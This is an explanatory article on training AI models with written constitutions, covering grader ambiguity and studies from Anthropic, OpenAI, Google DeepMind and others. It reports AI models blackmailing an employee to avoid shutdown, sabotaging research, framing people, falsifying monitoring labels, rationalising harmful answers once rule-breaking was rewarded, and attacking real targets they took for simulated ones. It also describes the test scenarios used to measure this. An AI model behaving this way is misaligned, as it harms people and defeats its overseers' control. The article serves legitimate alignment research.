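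A lenient verdict can be the right one. A grader given only the rule "be creative" may judge a reply not creative enough, while a grader also told that the user wanted a short factual answer may accept it. The study has no correct answers to show which verdict was better, but it shows that a developer can change how strict a constitution is by changing how many principles the grader sees.

Asking the models to go through the rules one by one made three of them more consistent and two less so. Training one model to match its own separate verdicts worked better, cutting its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Two automatically revised versions of the rules, which added explicit priorities and exceptions, also helped. They turned the same model's verdicts from inconsistent to consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of all test conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent in 4.0%.

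### Who interprets the principles

Written principles are easier to examine than human labels, because anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one of them. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can feasibly summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. Like OpenAI's safety rules, principles are also easy to revise, because a model can judge the answers again without new human labels. Anthropic also argued, in an early version of *Claude's Constitution*, that many researchers lack the time and money to have people review outputs.

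The main reply is that a short text leaves most decisions to the grader. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem for their broad principle. A model's idea of what is good for humanity comes from its training data, so it depends on culture and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before the system is in use.

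Longer constitutions also leave decisions to the grader. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The model should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety. The best answer could be a gentle suggestion to see a doctor or a blunt warning that the cause might be a brain tumor, depending on how the grader ranks these aims. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), Buyl and colleagues found that the principles conflict or none is decisive in a large share of the data used for such training. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favored the same answer.

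Even if graders agree on what each principle favors, they still have to combine the results. If two principles favor the gentle answer and a third, more important one favors the blunt answer, a majority vote picks the gentle answer, but a strict order of priority picks the blunt one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which concerns constitutions recovered from people's choices, notes that a language model given all the principles implicitly decides how to combine them. It proposes comparing the model's choices with those of explicit voting rules to measure how much the text leaves undecided.

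Courts face the same difficulty, but they have precedents, appeals and published reasons to limit it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI training lacks comparable safeguards. A model might take "minimize harm" to cover only physical injury in one case but also reputational damage in the next. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, and GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator after hearing of a deadly virus outside.

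Revising ambiguous rules made a panel of model judges more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot use, and so did telling the judges which method of interpretation to follow. Neither remedy guarantees that the judges settle on the meaning the rules' writers intended, so people still need to check some of the verdicts. They can't rely on the judges to point out the doubtful ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. Depending on the prompt, it answered with an unqualified yes or an unqualified no, each time with a tidy explanation.

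## Teaching a model the reasons for its principles

In Constitutional AI, the chatbot learns largely from a grader's choices, which don't include the grader's reasons. Anthropic now also trains its Claude models on text that explains the principles. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared examples of good conduct that reason carefully about values with examples that mostly just show the right act in *Teaching Claude Why*. An explanation states the properties that made the conduct good, which the model would have to infer from an example or a verdict alone.

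### Tests that tempt the model

The researchers measured misconduct with fictional dilemmas in which the model can reach its goal by acting unethically. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down and wipe it. The model can let the shutdown go ahead or threaten to expose him. In one of the other two tests, it has a chance to sabotage research, and in the other, to frame someone for a crime.

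Earlier research at Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools for sending email or changing files. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on expectations about AI learned from internet text, including science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

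### The same choice with better reasons

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a language model, the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average rate of misconduct on the three tests from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the training material resembled the tests. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, a reward model used in training on human feedback, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing good conduct in such situations.

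They then changed how the assistant wrote its responses. The best set of extra instructions told it to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training the model, so it learned only from the resulting responses. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

| Training text for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
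|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Dilemmas, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, right choice with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the last set contains roughly two million words.

The drop from 15% to 3% may not come from the reasons alone. In one published response written without the extra instructions, an AI that inspects damaged ships still gives a brief reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system, saying that doing so would compromise its integrity. In a response written with the instructions, the AI considers its duty not to falsify records, then plans to document the unfair way it is being measured and raise the matter through proper channels. The second response shows a better course of action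 as well as fuller reasoning, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table is the more surprising result, because the AI in those conversations faces no temptation itself. Instead, a user who could get what they want by breaking a norm or escaping oversight asks the AI what to do. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a new limit and says the choice belongs with the operations team, executives and perhaps regulators. It also asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the defenses that are easy to reverse.

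Claude made the advice data in six steps:

1. It divides the constitution into short sections.
2. It invents a scenario in which a user has a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. It drafts the user's message.
4. It reviews the message and makes it more realistic, for example by cutting background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
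5. It answers the message, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. It rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Misconduct was 22% before training. Training without step 4 reduced it to 2%, which is within the margin of error, but training without step 6 reduced it only to 19%.

This complicates the claim that giving reasons is what makes the training effective. The answers from step 5 were already thoughtful advice, written under instructions to follow the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too, yet training on them achieved almost nothing. The effect apparently depended on how well the answers and their reasoning matched the constitution, not just on whether they included reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the answers it later trained on, so it did not learn from a more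 capable model. It could already reason this way when given the constitution, and training made it do so without the text.

The advice set matched a set of dilemmas about 28 times its size, and it also seems to have generalized better. On an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many more kinds of behavior, the model trained on advice misbehaved less overall than models trained on either set of dilemmas. Similarly, the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, fell nearly to zero after Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the tests, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore hide a problem without removing it. However, the two Claude models differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison of training sets is better evidence.

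Although the tests put the model in a new setting, the advice was also aimed at the fault they measure. When Claude generated the scenarios, it had a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and it picked out the principles relevant to that behavior.

### Constitutions and stories as reading matter

In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the constitution to a model before it had learned to hold conversations. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, some of them critical of it, and added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only the blackmail test and a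 model with little safety training.

Stories can include a character's reasons for acting and its unspoken thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the other documents, which cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail. The researchers wrote many of them to show psychological skills such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

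A model could learn from such documents to recite its principles without acting on them. To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models and found that those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the models had read different amounts of text, and more reading could improve recall and behavior independently. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents describe.

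Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a clearer gap between recall and conduct when it tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Its early models could list the traits the documents described but didn't reliably show them in conversation. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about principles supplied in their instructions. Under hostile questioning, the models cited principles and offered alternatives more often when they refused, but their refusal rate did not change significantly.

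### What Anthropic did not compare

This work does not compare people who explain their standards with people who choose between answers. People wrote the constitution, the instructions for each step and some notes on what made the drafts unrealistic, and language models wrote the training text. A direct test would give two groups of experts the same number of hours, have one group explain its standards and the other pick the better answers, and train the same model on what each group produced.

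The closest the study comes to such a test is the preference model's poor performance, which provides little evidence about human preferences. The model was judging a kind of situation it apparently hadn't learned to judge, and it only chose which transcripts to keep. New human comparisons of answers to these dilemmas might have worked much better. The factor of 28 compares the amount of text used in training, not the total cost. Each advice conversation took several rounds of drafting and revision, and the researchers tried many versions of the data before arriving at this one.

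The study also comes from one company, which tested its own models using tests it chose. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the misconduct tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Anthropic has since published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems and coached whistleblowers.

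### Different reasons for the same cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that explanations change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

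The cheese conversations fit both explanations, just as a physician's choice between two paracetamol answers fits many sets of weights. Here the documents determined which explanation the model carried over to new subjects. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, because mentioning the two side by side wasn't enough.

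Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce misconduct in scenarios like Anthropic's. Training on documents and then example conversations cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included the model's private reasoning, cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of those conversations, though, the second model's rate fell close to zero even without the documents, so giving explanations first may matter most when examples are scarce.

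They also tested reasons against more detailed rules. All three versions of their document had the same five rules. One stated them without explanation, one added the reasons, and one added narrower subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct. They differed more in how often the model twisted a rule to excuse a harmful act, for example by arguing that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent:

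| Document | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| With subrules | 12% | 2% |
| With reasons | 2% | 0% |

This supports teaching reasons over adding rules, at least for that kind of excuse. But Li and colleagues worked in Anthropic's fellowship program and Kutasov was one of their advisers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Support and contrary results from elsewhere

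Google DeepMind's experiment is more independent, although it borrowed its methods from Anthropic's. The team trained Gemini on advice conversations and tested it on four quite different tasks. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm a delusion. Training on the conversations improved results on all four, from mildly to significantly, and training on documents improved most of them. As in Anthropic's study, having a model critique and rewrite the first draft seemed to matter most.

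The team did not compare training text with and without reasons, so its results support the general method more than the claim about explanations. The team spent many weeks on documents without a positive result, and training on them often damaged the model's other abilities. Conversations could also teach the wrong lesson. After training on many sensible examples of an assistant asking for clarification, one model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

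*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a mostly negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents that describe AI systems choosing the right action and explain why they avoid the wrong one. They trained another copy on documents about AI systems that misbehave. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, however, the two copies behaved about equally well in most realistic conversations, and on agent tasks neither differed clearly from a copy trained without such documents.

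The exception was the blackmail test, where the copy that had read about good behavior did better. That agrees with Anthropic's result but also suggests that blackmail may be an unusually easy test for this sort of training. OpenAI's documents were also of a different kind. They described fictional choices, many in similar scenarios, and did not set out the model's own constitution. The researchers also left out safety training, which Anthropic found added to the effect of its documents.

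In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the effect of reasons more directly. They taught copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b one of three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from the rule of loyalty to America. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against helping with serious harm whenever a harmful request was disguised as a math problem.

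After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models that had learned a constitution. After 120 steps there was little difference. It hardly mattered which constitution the models had learned, and a model taught a constitution without the rule against harm took about as long to become harmful. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions argued that their rules didn't apply. One reasoned that a shiv, a homemade knife, was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem instead. The models with constitutions seem to have argued this way more often because they had learned rules that they then needed to explain away.

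This contradicts Kutasov and colleagues less than it may appear to. In their experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through further training, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, which the constitution also called for. They say their methods might not stop a model from learning to game a task that rewards gaming. The reasons in Khursheed and colleagues' constitution were also odd. It tells the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which does little to help a model decide whether a knife is harmful. A constitution that explained the harm itself might have held up better, though perhaps not much better after 120 steps of training that rewarded breaking it.

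### Judgment and firm rules in current documents

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rests on the same idea as the company's training research. The earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than situational judgment, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that explaining its intentions and reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. It grants that rules are predictable and make behavior easier to evaluate, but says they "fail to anticipate every situation" (quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026) and can lead to bad outcomes when a model follows them rigidly.

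The feverish child is such a case, because a rule like Sparrow's against medical advice would keep a chatbot from stating the dose. A chatbot that knows the rule exists to prevent harm from careless or unqualified advice can give the standard dose for the child's weight and list the signs that call for a doctor. But it can also wrongly decide that the reason doesn't apply.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised document rests on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with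 care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the document and says it is testing new ways to teach them the values.

The two companies still differ over how much to leave to the model's judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. The Spec warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, it may point out that the user could regret this, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz mainly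 complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

People can check whether a model has followed a firm rule. If a user asks for a single haiku, any grader can tell whether the reply contains anything else. OpenAI found that adding a short criterion of this kind to test questions made automated grading against the Model Spec more accurate, even though the Spec alone should have been sufficient. Writing or checking each criterion took a little human work, but it also let the researchers see where models were misreading the Spec. *Self-CTRL* (2026) likewise assumes, but does not show, that judges will agree more when they apply precise rules than when they apply an aim such as being "good and respectful".

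A firm rule can also prevent a particular excuse. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets because it had convinced itself that they were simulated. A model that relies on judgment may reach the same conclusion whenever a task looks artificial. Under OpenAI's revised Spec, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task seems to be a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions to the contrary. Without such instructions, the model doesn't have to work out whether the situation is real.
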